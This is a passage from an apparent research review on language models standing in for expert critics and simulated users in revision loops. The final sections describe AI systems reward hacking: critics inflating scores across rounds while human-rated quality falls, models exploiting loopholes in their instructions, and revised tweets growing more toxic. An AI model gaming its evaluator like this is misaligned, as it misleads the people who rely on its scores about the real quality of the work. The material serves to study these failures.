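| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
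| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. A developer who checks a proxy against one group therefore can't assume it will represent another equally well. The same caution probably applies to experts, though this study didn't test any.

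### When people object, and when proxies do

A critic's main job is to object at the right moments, and a proxy could object as often as the expert does but at different moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes how often simulated users object from when they object. The study takes WildChat conversations in which a user stated a position and the assistant then clearly challenged or endorsed it. A simulator writes the user's next message based on the conversation up to that point, and Huang compares it with the real user's message. A judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, labels a message as pushback if it doubts, disputes or rejects what the assistant said, or insists on the user's position.

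Let $\Delta$ be the rate of pushback after challenges minus the rate after endorsements. The stance gap is

$$D=\Delta_{\text{sim}}-\Delta_{\text{real}}.$$

If a simulator objects too often by the same amount in both situations, the gap $D$ is zero, so $D$ measures only whether the simulator responds to being contradicted as real users do. A negative value means it responds less than they do. The table gives the percentage of messages containing pushback. The real users' figures vary because each simulator covered a slightly different set of conversations.

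| Simulator | After a challenge: simulated / real | After an endorsement: simulated / real | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 / 20.5 | 27.1 / 8.2 | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 / 19.7 | 25.6 / 7.9 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 / 21.4 | 33.0 / 9.4 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 / 21.2 | 23.6 / 9.4 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 / 21.2 | 7.1 / 9.4 | −0.05 |

Luna, the main simulator, objected just as often when the assistant agreed with the user as when it disagreed. Its gap has a 95% interval from −0.17 to −0.08, based on 1,777 conversations. Sonnet and Opus responded to contradiction about as much as real users did, but objected far more often overall. Their results come from only 200 conversations.

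Luna's objections depended on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time if a model judged the assistant's position correct and 48.8% of the time if the model judged it incorrect. After an endorsement, the figures were 16.2% and 58.1%. Real users' rates rose much less, from 19.3% to 23.8% after challenges and from 7.2% to 12.2% after endorsements. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

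Luna also disagreed in a way that the pushback label doesn't cover. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant…"), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. A model classified about half of 40 such messages as insisting on the original position. Counting such messages as pushback would shrink the gap to between −0.08 and −0.05.

Huang tried two remedies. The first, showing Luna three real replies from similar conversations, brought its overall rate of pushback closer to real users', at about 24%, but it still objected about equally often after challenges and endorsements. A proxy built from an expert's old comments may likewise learn how she writes but not when she would object. The second was to instruct Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On those conversations, the difference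 between challenges and endorsements rose to 0.12, close to real users' 0.10. But Luna still disputed 52.0% of the challenges judged incorrect, barely fewer than before, so it may only have been following the instruction to react to agreement.

These results depend heavily on models judging models. No people labelled the messages using the study's definitions, the main judge comes from the same family as Luna, and one of two alternative judges found a gap near zero. The evidence that simulators differ from one another is also exploratory. Still, the results suggest that proxies are not always too cooperative. The older models in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study complained too little, whereas all but one of these newer models objected too much. A developer would have to measure how a given proxy behaves on the task at hand.

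### Students who can't stay wrong

Luna's corrections suggest that a model's own knowledge affects how it plays a role. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested something similar under more controlled conditions, by telling a model to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer and then having it respond to a teacher's feedback.

Suppose a student calculates 182 − 125 as 63 because in each column she takes the smaller digit from the larger. Targeted feedback addresses that mistake. Misaligned feedback addresses a different mistake that she hasn't made, and generic feedback reports only that the answer is wrong. A student who holds the misconception should usually move to 57 only after the targeted feedback. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of cases in which the simulated student switches to the correct answer after each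 kind, the Selective Flip Score is

$$\text{SFS}=F_T-\tfrac12(F_M+F_G).$$

The measure is 1 for a student who always corrects herself after targeted feedback and never without it, and 0 for a student who ignores what the feedback is about.

Do and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, and their scores were close to zero. On a set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer in 91% of cases after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. Qwen3-4B switched in 94%, 93% and 92% of cases, for a score of 0.01. Asking Llama to consider whether the feedback applied to its reasoning raised its score only to 0.14.

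This probably happens because the model never held the misconception. It can subtract correctly, so any hint that the answer is wrong prompts it to drop the role and solve the problem again. The misaligned condition supports this explanation especially well, because a student who followed that advice would have no reason to arrive at 57.

The test was demanding, though, because the models were given the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, and had to infer the misconception before they could stick to it. The test also didn't compare the models with real pupils, some of whom would find their own mistake on hearing that the answer was wrong. Even so, a pupil who believes in her method would be unlikely to switch in more than 90% of cases regardless of the feedback.

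Training helped much more than prompting. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write examples of students who changed their minds only after targeted feedback. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the score by as much as 0.56. The examples followed the researchers' own definition of a faithful student, so the trained models may still differ from real students.

The danger to a feedback loop is greatest when the proxy plays someone who knows less than the model or disagrees with it. A proxy for a twelve-year-old may find an explanation clear because the model already understands the subject. If the tomato grower's experience contradicts standard gardening advice, the proxy may side with the standard advice without saying so.

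### Where proxies do track human ratings

*SimulatorArena* provides the best evidence in favour of proxies. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or on writing emails, stories and blog posts. Afterwards, people rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each user in new conversations with the same assistants, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated those conversations.

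The researchers averaged the simulated and human ratings of nine assistants within 27 groups for each kind of task. Each group covered one assistant at one of three levels of difficulty (for tutoring) or with one of three types of document (for writing). They compared the two sets of averages using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when both sets put the groups in the same order. Adding profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing.

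These results are good, and the judge's errors account for some of the shortfall. When the same judge rated the real users' conversations, its ratings correlated with the users' ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Using simulated users therefore reduced accuracy slightly in tutoring and rather more in writing, where a user contributes more of the content.

The most useful profile depended on the task. In tutoring, the best profile described how the person interacted, including how long her messages were and how she gave feedback. In writing, the best profile also included what she knew and what she wanted from the document. Describing only her writing style made little difference in either task.

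Two conditions made the task easier than simulating an expert would be. First, the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulators were imitating, so the simulators already had information about how each person had behaved on that task. A developer working from an expert's old comments would have to predict the expert's reaction to something new. Second, averaging about 17 conversations per group hides a lot of individual variation. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they gave different ratings 78.5% of the time and differed by more than a point 41.9% of the time.

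Some of the agreement may also come from how easy it was to tell the weakest assistants from the rest. In writing, at least, most assistants received similar ratings, but Microsoft's small Phi-3 models did clearly worse. A developer comparing refiners by how much people will like them on average can reasonably start with profile-based proxies and confirm the result with a smaller number of people. Acting as a critic is harder for the same proxy, because it could rank the refiners correctly and still ask each of them for the wrong changes.

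## When the proxy's critique differs from the expert's

A proxy can miss a fault, ask for a change the expert would reject, weigh the faults differently than she would, or approve the draft too early. An invented letter shows how each error affects the text.

### A letter with ten criteria

A tenant has moved out, and her lawyer needs a letter asking the landlord to return the deposit. The lawyer has ten criteria in mind, and the refiner's first draft meets four of them. The critic is a proxy told to respond as an experienced housing lawyer, and it can't see the lawyer's criteria.

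| The lawyer's criterion | First draft | Proxy's critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the amount of the deposit | Met | No comment | Met |
| Gives the dates of the tenancy | Met | No comment | Met |
| Keeps a civil tone | Met | No comment | Met |
| Says nothing about the stained carpet | Met | Asks for a mention of it | Unmet |
| Cites the deposit clause in the lease | Unmet | Asks for this | Met |
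| Sets a date for payment | Unmet | Asks for this | Met |
| Explains how to pay | Unmet | Asks for this | Met |
| Refers to the final inspection | Unmet | Asks for this | Met |
| Goes to the letting agent as well | Unmet | No comment | Unmet |
| Leaves out any threat to sue | Unmet | No comment | Unmet |

The proxy asks for the letter to mention the carpet because answering the landlord's likely complaint makes the letter look fair and thorough. The lawyer leaves the carpet out because her client gains nothing by raising a complaint that the landlord hasn't made.

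Suppose the expert has $n$ criteria and the draft meets $m$ of them. The proxy names a share $r$ of the unmet ones, and its requests break $b$ that were already met. If the refiner does everything the proxy asks, the expert will count

$$m+r(n-m)-b=4+\tfrac{4}{6}\times 6-1=7.$$

The proxy is now satisfied, while the lawyer counts seven out of ten. More rounds with the same proxy add nothing, because it doesn't see the three remaining faults as faults. (A real proxy's comments vary from run to run, so another round might turn up the letting agent, but it might equally turn up another unwelcome request.)

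This example assumes that the refiner incorporates critiques perfectly, which is an idealisation. In a real loop, as Jiang and colleagues point out in their work on exact feedback, you can't tell from a poor revision whether the critique or the refiner was at fault. Here the fault is in the critique. A refiner that followed critiques less closely would take longer to reach seven, and a better one still couldn't get past it.

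Counting criteria also gives them equal weight, which the lawyer wouldn't do. Suppose that not mentioning the carpet matters as much to her as five ordinary criteria. The first draft then scores 8 out of 14 and the revision 7, so the loop has made the letter worse. A proxy can find most of the faults an expert would find and still make a draft worse if it is wrong about what matters most.

Early approval is different because the proxy could have found more. Suppose it asks for the lease clause, the inspection and the carpet, then declares the letter ready. The lawyer would also have asked for the payment date and instructions, and so would the proxy if it had read the letter again. More rounds can fix this, as long as something other than the proxy's approval decides when to stop. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers mostly gave more positive feedback than people did, so early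 approval is a real risk.

### What human and model reviewers criticise

*Beyond Human-Likeness* gives a better idea of how critiques differ in substance. It covers 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, plus one review of each paper by Gemma 3. The researchers split the reviews into individual weaknesses and questions and used a model to label them. They counted a weakness as high-order if it concerned the paper's ideas, significance or acknowledgment of its limits, rather than a missing detail or a flaw in procedure.

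The totals imply that a human review contained about 7 weaknesses and 3 questions, and a Gemma review about 13 weaknesses and 10 questions. A refiner that receives 23 points has to decide which ones matter, while a human reviewer has already partly made that decision by leaving things out.

The researchers also tried an "expert" prompt on 600 of the papers. It told Gemma to consider whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported the claims, and other matters that experienced reviewers raise. The resulting reviews were shorter, with about 8 weaknesses and 8 questions each.

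The prompt changed the form of the criticisms much more than the choice of points. The study counts a weakness as "expert-like" if it is both high-order and supported by explicit reasoning. By this measure, 8.8% of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers were expert-like, compared with 11.6% for the uninstructed model and 37.7% for the instructed model. A developer who checked the instructed proxy with this measure alone would conclude that it was about four times as expert as the human reviewers. But with the instructions, the share of the model's questions that pointed towards a concrete improvement fell from 36.4% to 30.7%, further below the human figure of 43.7%.

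A likely reason is that the prompt describes what expert criticism covers without supplying the knowledge behind it. Gemma can always write a paragraph on whether a contribution is significant, but it may lack information about which contributions people in a particular subfield care about.

The measures of form are the less reliable part of this evidence. Human auditors' agreement with Gemma's labels was only 0.31 (1 would be perfect) on whether a weakness was supported by reasoning, and 0.54 on high-order weaknesses. A second model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the auditors more closely and reproduced most of the differences between people and the uninstructed model. The study also compares overall rates rather than individual points, so a person and a model could have identical rates while objecting to different things in every paper.

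A better critique makes a better revision more likely, though it doesn't guarantee one. For *FeedEval* (2026), three education specialists compared 300 pairs of essays revised by a small model. One revision in each pair used feedback that an automatic filter had rated highly, and the other used feedback it had rated poorly. The specialists preferred the revision based on the highly rated feedback 70.3% of the time.

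### What one particular reader wants

Scientific reviewers share some public standards, but *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that belong to one person. Its system, MyScholarQA, writes research reports for a particular researcher. It infers her profile from papers she chooses, proposes actions for each of her questions (such as adding a section on metrics), and carries out the ones she approves.

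The team first tested the system with invented users and model judges. Given a user's profile, the judges picked the tailored actions over generic ones more than 91% of the time. When five real users tried an early version, they liked the two kinds about equally. The comparison is loose because the trial was small and the system was an early version, but the gap is wide enough to raise doubts about the judges.

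Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. Their objections to the rest included nine common faults that the automatic measures had not covered. For example, some profiles described a feature of one paper as if it applied to all the person's work, some actions were so specific that they would have narrowed the report too much, and some reports were too vague to be informative.

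The researchers next tested whether four language models could predict these objections. For each kind of fault, they gave each model the output, the background information the participant had seen, a definition of the fault and six examples, and asked it to predict whether the participant had been satisfied. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a model that always answered "satisfied" would be right two times in three. None did significantly better than that.

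These models were acting as judges, but a critic also has to decide whether the person would object before it writes anything. The models had an advantage over an ordinary proxy because the prompt told them which kind of fault to look for. But the test was deliberately hard, since one of the two liked outputs was always the one closest in style to the disliked one. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt, or a model trained on more data, might do better.

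### Human and model critics in the same loop

Two older studies compared critics by how well the refiner did with their comments. The models in these studies are long out of date, so the studies' designs matter more than their scores.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built MINT, a benchmark of 586 reasoning, programming and decision-making problems. The decision-making problems took place in a text-only simulation of a household. The refiner could run Python code and had up to five turns to solve each problem. In the main experiments, GPT-4 played a helpful user and commented on the refiner's work. To check whether GPT-4 was a fair substitute for a person, the researchers had GPT-3.5 continue after one turn of feedback from either a human annotator or GPT-4. GPT-3.5 solved 32.7% of the problems with human feedback and 33.6% with GPT-4's.

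Annotators also compared the critiques directly. They rated GPT-4's more helpful in 54.9% of cases, the human ones more helpful in 8.8%, and the two equal in the rest. Yet the difference in problems solved was just 0.9 points. How helpful a critique looks therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it helps, and reading a proxy's comments is not a safe way to choose a proxy.

The near-equality held for GPT-4 but not for model critics in general. Over a full run, GPT-4's feedback raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 15.2 points, while feedback from another version of GPT-3.5 lowered it by 10.4. CodeLlama 34B Instruct was much worse than GPT-3.5 at solving the problems, but its feedback still raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 3.2 points. GPT-4's main attraction was its price. A person took 96 seconds on average to write one piece of feedback, at about $90 per hundred pieces, and Wang and colleagues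 estimated that using GPT-4 cost roughly 7% as much as hiring people.

*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that a model critic did better than human critics. The task was to detect lies in messages between players of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. GPT-3 read a conversation, the state of the board and the players' moves, then listed the messages it thought were lies. A critic who didn't know which messages were lies commented on the list, and GPT-4 revised it. The critics were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three experienced tournament players.

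The score, F1, combines the share of flagged messages that really were lies with the share of lies that were flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.093 on this data. Banerjee and colleagues report most results as relative gains, which imply roughly these scores:

| Critic | F1 for lies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 |
| The most helpful of the three players | 0.23 |
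| The three players on average | 0.20 |
| None (GPT-4 answers from scratch) | 0.22 |

With an average player's comments, GPT-4 did slightly worse than when it answered from scratch. This doesn't necessarily mean the comments misled it, because it was also working from GPT-3's list in the critique conditions.

The three players were paid $300 in total, and each spent about four hours on 102 conversations. GPT-4's comments cost $7.59. They were also several times longer than the players', but length was only weakly related to improvement. Relevance to the case mattered, since performance fell significantly when the researchers shuffled GPT-4's comments between conversations. A second round of GPT-4 feedback did not significantly improve performance.

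GPT-4's advantage came largely from pointing out lies that GPT-3 had missed, whereas the players focused on messages GPT-3 had wrongly flagged. In one conversation, France lied to England that Germany had offered to move a fleet to the North Sea. GPT-3 missed the lie, and the player discussed only the message GPT-3 had flagged. GPT-4 pointed out that Germany had ordered the fleet to Belgium and suggested that France might have been lying. The inference is weak, since Germany could have made the offer and broken its word, but the conclusion was right.

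All the conversations involved the winner of a single game, lies were rare, and the human side of the comparison had only three people. The paper's title claims far more than this evidence can support. The study does show that an expert who spends two minutes on a case can be less useful than a model that checks every message against the board.

### Why checkable tasks favour the proxy

Both of these studies judged revisions against an answer key. MINT's problems have known solutions, and the Diplomacy players had marked their own lies as they sent them, so neither the human critic nor the proxy set the standard for a better revision. The tournament players knew the game well, but they had no more access to the sender's intentions than GPT-4 did. On such tasks, a model with knowledge of the subject can match a human critic, or find more faults, by checking the text thoroughly.

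The lawyer's own judgment is the only standard for her letter. If she doesn't want the carpet mentioned in a letter she will sign, mentioning it is a fault, however sensible it looks to someone else. A proxy can't outdo her by her own standard, and it can equal her only by reproducing her criteria. Some of these are tacit (she applies them but has never written them down), so they may be missing from the proxy's training data and from any profile of her. In Yen and colleagues' experiments, critics without a rubric were in a similar position, and their comments fixed no more than fresh attempts did.

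Most real tasks mix criteria that can be checked, such as whether the letter states the right deposit, with matters of judgement, such as whether its tone will annoy this landlord. A proxy may be as good as the lawyer at the first kind and nearly useless at the second, and a single average score would hide the difference.

More recent comparisons of people and proxies mostly measure behaviour or ratings rather than the quality of the revised text. Dou and colleagues, for example, conclude that user simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. The SME-C study of financial briefs did measure revised texts, but it had no simulated expert. The findings from MINT and the Diplomacy games therefore shouldn't be extended to tasks where the expert's preferences are the standard.

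### The dispute over feedback from real users

If people's comments contain information that models lack, revisions that use them should be better. Researchers disagree about whether they are.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the comments people make during ordinary chats, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" When a user was dissatisfied with an answer, they had a stronger model write two new ones, one given the original answer and the user's complaint, and the other given only the user's original question. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them, compared the two. In conversations from LMSYS, a collection of chats in which people were trying out different models, the answer written with feedback won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't. Training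 on such answers gave mixed results, and Liu and colleagues describe user feedback as noisy.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that the judges fail to recognise its value. Their planted errors were of four kinds:

- swapping a cause and its effect
- leaving out a necessary detail, such as the condition that limits a database deletion to inactive users
- replacing a name, number or software library with a related but wrong one
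- reversing a logical condition, such as "true" for "false"

Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors and wrote the feedback, in the style of a hasty user. A comment on a reversed cause might give the correction ("Other way around, X causes Y"), name the problem ("That's backward") or only object ("Nope"). Giving the correction raised the repair rate by about nine points when Gemini 3 Flash was the refiner and by over 30 when Qwen3-8B was. The paper's text reports lower rates for Qwen3-8B (42.7% rising to 77.9%) than its tables do, but the gain is similar.

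These comments were correct by design, because their writer had planted the error. They show how much a correct critique helps, but not how often real users write one. Annotators who checked a sample found that 92.2% of the altered answers to technical questions were clearly wrong, compared with only 59.4% of the altered creative writing, so the main results cover only the technical questions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the revision made with feedback ("informed") with the one made without ("uninformed"). The judge didn't see the feedback. The table shows how often it preferred each, in per cent, with ties making up the rest:

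| Refiner and type of feedback | All pairs: informed / uninformed | Pairs where only the informed revision fixed the fault: informed / uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 27.2 / 37.8 | 54.6 / 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 51.2 / 34.3 | 80.8 / 17.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real users | 32.5 / 55.4 | 34.0 / 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, real users | 35.0 / 51.8 | 54.0 / 40.5 |

Preferring the uninformed revision can be correct, because both revisions may have fixed the fault and the uninformed one may be better in other ways. The last column excludes those cases, so the informed revision should always win there.

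A judge also seems to have more trouble when it is no more capable than the refiner. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions of the planted errors, it chose the fixed version 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding polish didn't solve the problem. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash revise its own uninformed revisions again, with or without the feedback. The judge chose the version that used feedback in 34.2% of the 123 cases where only that version fixed the fault.

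The figures in the last column depend on another model's labels for which revisions fixed the fault. For Gemini and the planted errors, the column covers only 205 of 2,000 pairs, so even a few labelling mistakes would matter. If the labelling model missed 3% of the successful uninformed repairs, about 50 of the 205 pairs wouldn't belong there. Without them, the judge's accuracy would be about 64% instead of 54.6%, assuming it judged those pairs as it judged pairs in general. That is still poor, so labelling mistakes on this scale can't explain the whole result.

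The result for real users is much less reliable, because the labelling model agreed only weakly with human annotators on these comments. The label also means only that the revision did what the user asked, which may not have improved the output. The 34% may therefore include many cases where the judge was right.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started both revisions from the same draft, so the feedback was the only difference. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the answer with feedback started from a weaker model's draft, while its competitor was written from scratch. A poor draft could have weakened the answer with feedback, so we can infer little about the comment's value from its 48% win rate. The drop to 19% when the reward model wasn't given the complaint supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' view of the judges. A judge that isn't told the user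 wanted a labelled axis has little basis for rewarding one. But if comments were as valuable as Don-Yehiya and colleagues claim, one would expect the answer with feedback to win more than 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, even starting from a poor draft.

There is good evidence that a specific comment helps a refiner fix the fault it names, but weaker evidence that comments from real users make answers better as a whole. The most direct test would be to have the people who wrote the comments read the new answers, which neither study did. Given the planted-error results, a developer who uses a model judge to compare revisions based on a proxy's comments with revisions based on an expert's may undervalue the expert's comments, especially where the expert knew something the models did not.

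### When the expert is wrong

When a proxy disagrees with the expert, the expert may be the one who is wrong. In the Diplomacy games, players recorded whether they believed each message they received, and their F1 for detecting lies was only 0.247. The three tournament players also disagreed with each other, and if one said a message was a lie and another said it was true, one of them was wrong. According to GPT-4, at least two of the three contradicted each other on 54 of the 102 conversations.

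People may also approve of things that a good critic should reject. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing them. A proxy that learned to approve whenever these users do would simulate them well but be a bad critic.

A poor imitation of a person can also give useful critiques. Huang's main simulator imitated real users poorly, partly because its objections depended so much on whether the assistant was right. But a critic that identifies false claims helps a refiner even if the person it stands in for would have missed them.

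Whether to follow the expert's critique or the proxy's depends on what the criterion is about. If the lawyer asks for a deposit of £1,200 but the lease says £1,250, a proxy that has read the lease is right to object. If she wants the carpet left out, the proxy has no comparable source to cite against her. Many critiques fall between these two cases, such as the eye surgeon's preference for two weeks without hair-washing, which was a medical judgement. Another surgeon might reasonably have accepted one week.

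Even when the proxy is right about a fact, it matters how the correction reaches the expert. If the proxy tells the lawyer that her figure differs from the lease, she can check it and may discover that the tenant paid the deposit in two parts. If it has the refiner change the number, she may sign the letter without knowing about the disagreement.

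## What many rounds against a proxy do, and how expert checks correct them

A single critique from a proxy can do only limited harm. After one such critique, the deposit letter met four more of the lawyer's criteria but no longer met one it had met before. Over many rounds the harm can build up, because each revision aims at the proxy's approval and the next critique starts from the result. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing the task well. Researchers mostly study this in training, but in-context reward hacking happens without any training, as the model revises its output. The proxy's scores rise over the rounds, while quality as judged by people stalls or falls.

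### How revision optimises the proxy's opinion

Each critique identifies changes that would raise the proxy's rating of the draft. The refiner makes those changes, and the next round starts from the revised draft. Repeating this amounts to a search for texts that the proxy rates highly, although the models' parameters stay fixed. The search favours texts that the proxy overrates as readily as texts that deserve their high ratings.

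Choosing among drafts is the simplest case in which a proxy's score rises more than real quality does. Suppose the score is $s=q+e$, where the draft's real quality $q$ and the proxy's error $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a program writes five drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, that draft's score will average $1.163\times\sqrt2=1.64$ points above the mean. Half of this comes from quality and half from error, so an expert would see an average gain of 0.82.

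Quality still rises in this example. It would fall only if the features that the proxy overrates made the text worse, as when a proxy rewards ornate wording that readers dislike. Critiques can also lead the refiner to such texts faster than chance would, because they name the features to add.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares this kind of optimisation with training. If $\hat J_t$ is the average proxy score after $t$ rounds and $J_t$ is the average quality on the same scale, the proxy gap is $g_t=\hat J_t-J_t$, of which the rounds have added $g_t-g_0$. A proxy that scores every draft one point too high has a gap from the start, but it ranks drafts correctly and does no harm as a guide. In one case Wahi reports, an automatic revision of a system's prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had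 adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats it as a general rule that true quality peaks and then falls if you optimise a learned proxy hard enough. Wahi is more careful, citing an analysis in which quality can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the proxy's errors lie. Finding out how many rounds are too many therefore requires measurement.

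### The essay study

The best-known measurement comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), though its models are now long out of date. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tried to improve 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications, over five rounds. The same model acted as both refiner and critic, under different prompts. The critic wrote comments and scored each essay from 1 to 10, overall and for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. Both roles had the rubric and sample essays with scores, and neither prompt mentioned that the other party was a model.

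The researchers suspected that the growing conversation mattered, so they varied how much of it each role could see. The refiner and the critic each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings. With 23 essays per setting, each model produced 92 series of six essays, each including the original.

To measure quality, Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three annotators rated each essay with the same rubric, and nobody rated two versions of the same essay. The researchers also had the model score each essay without any of the earlier conversation. Like the annotators' ratings, these scores did not influence later drafts.

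The scores GPT-3.5 gave as critic started close to the human annotators' scores and then climbed well above them, while the annotators' scores stalled and fell in the last round. The annotators' scores kept improving only for conventions. On the other criteria, they stopped improving after one round or began to fall. The scores GPT-4 gave as critic were also too high, but the annotators' scores rose towards the end.

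With GPT-3.5, the gap between the critic's scores and the human scores was clear when the refiner and critic saw the same number of previous rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, each setting had only 23 essays, so this does not show that the gap had disappeared.

One printed series of drafts shows that a score can rise while the text gets worse. A student describes arriving at a choir practice that almost nobody attended. The sky was brightening, "but I felt a shadow enveloping me". The critic gave the essay 5 for details and asked for more vivid sensory description. The revision replaced the shadow with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment", which is less vivid, but the details score rose to 8. Two rounds later, the refiner returned its previous draft unchanged,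 and the critic lowered the details score from 9 to 7.

### Why the judge without the history matters

The scores from the model judge that wasn't given the conversation stayed close to the human scores. It was the same model, scoring the same essays with the same rubric, so GPT-3.5's general preferences about essays can't explain the inflated scores. Something about judging with the conversation in context must have caused them.

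Pan and colleagues suggest that the refiner and critic, being the same model, misread the rubric in the same way and drift towards texts that both overrate. This fits the stronger effect of shared context, but a misreading built into the model should also have raised the scores from the judge outside the loop. A simpler explanation is that a critic that can see its earlier requests gives credit for the attempt to meet them. The choir essay's score for details fits this explanation, because the revision followed a request for vividness.

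The simpler account also has a problem. A critic that sees one previous round gets the same information whether the refiner sees one round or three, yet the gap was clear only when the refiner saw one. Either the refiner wrote different essays when it saw more rounds, or the study was too small for a reliable comparison of the settings. Pan and colleagues call some of their trends counterintuitive.

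In any feedback loop, it is useful to distinguish changes in the text from changes in how it is rated. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) applies this distinction to groups of models, where comments from other models can change both an answer and its score. A developer can separate the two effects by having another judge rescore each draft without seeing the earlier rounds. If the critic's scores rise but this judge's scores do not, the critic's standard has changed.

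### Self-bias and side effects

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied the inflation under the name of self-bias, a model's tendency to overrate its own output. If $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for output $i$ and $\theta_i$ the true quality, then over $n$ outputs

$$\text{Bias}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb E[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right).$$

In one study, six models of the time refined their own translations, and similar tests covered mathematics and writing sentences with required words. Self-bias grew over the rounds in all three tasks. The translations became more fluent and easier to understand, but not more accurate.

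For most of the translations, an automatic comparison with a human translation served as the measure of true quality. As a check, a graduate student marked errors in 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth. Scores run from −25 to 0, so the bias can't exceed 25.

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
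| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes but no longer did. GPT-4's first attempt described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Two rounds later, "rats without diabetes" had become "non-diabetic rats". The human rater still scored it −11, but GPT-4 now found no errors and scored it 0.

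Part of this growth follows from the design. The loop accepted a revision only if the model's own score for it was higher, which favored revisions that the model overrated by chance. In another test, Xu and colleagues had smaller models pick the best of several translations by their own scores. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.8 with a single translation and 20.9 when it chose among 32. This increase is in the direction that the five-draft calculation predicts.

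A third study from 2024, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, looked at harm that the score doesn't cover. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and others report that when models revised tweets to attract more engagement, the tweets also became more toxic. The loop achieved its stated aim, but nobody had included avoiding toxicity in it. In the essay study, by contrast, the critic and the annotators used the same rubric, and their scores still diverged. The studies also differ in their evidence, since the toxicity study used simulated people and the essay study used human readers.

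### What current models do

No one seems to have published a replication of the essay study that uses models from 2025 or 2026 and tracks both the proxy's scores and human scores each round. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) uses the term in-context reward hacking, but for models that exploit a loophole in their written instructions. The models did so in 50% to 70% of cases, and having them rewrite the instructions first removed most of the flaws. This helps when the rubric is at fault, but in the essay study the model and the annotators used the same rubric.

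The closest experiment to a replication is in Alexander (2026), *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each found a dataset, analysed it and wrote a short paper. A grader commented on 26 rubric items, and the writer revised twice. Every model graded every model's papers, including its own, in three runs per pairing. The average score rose from 59% to 76%.

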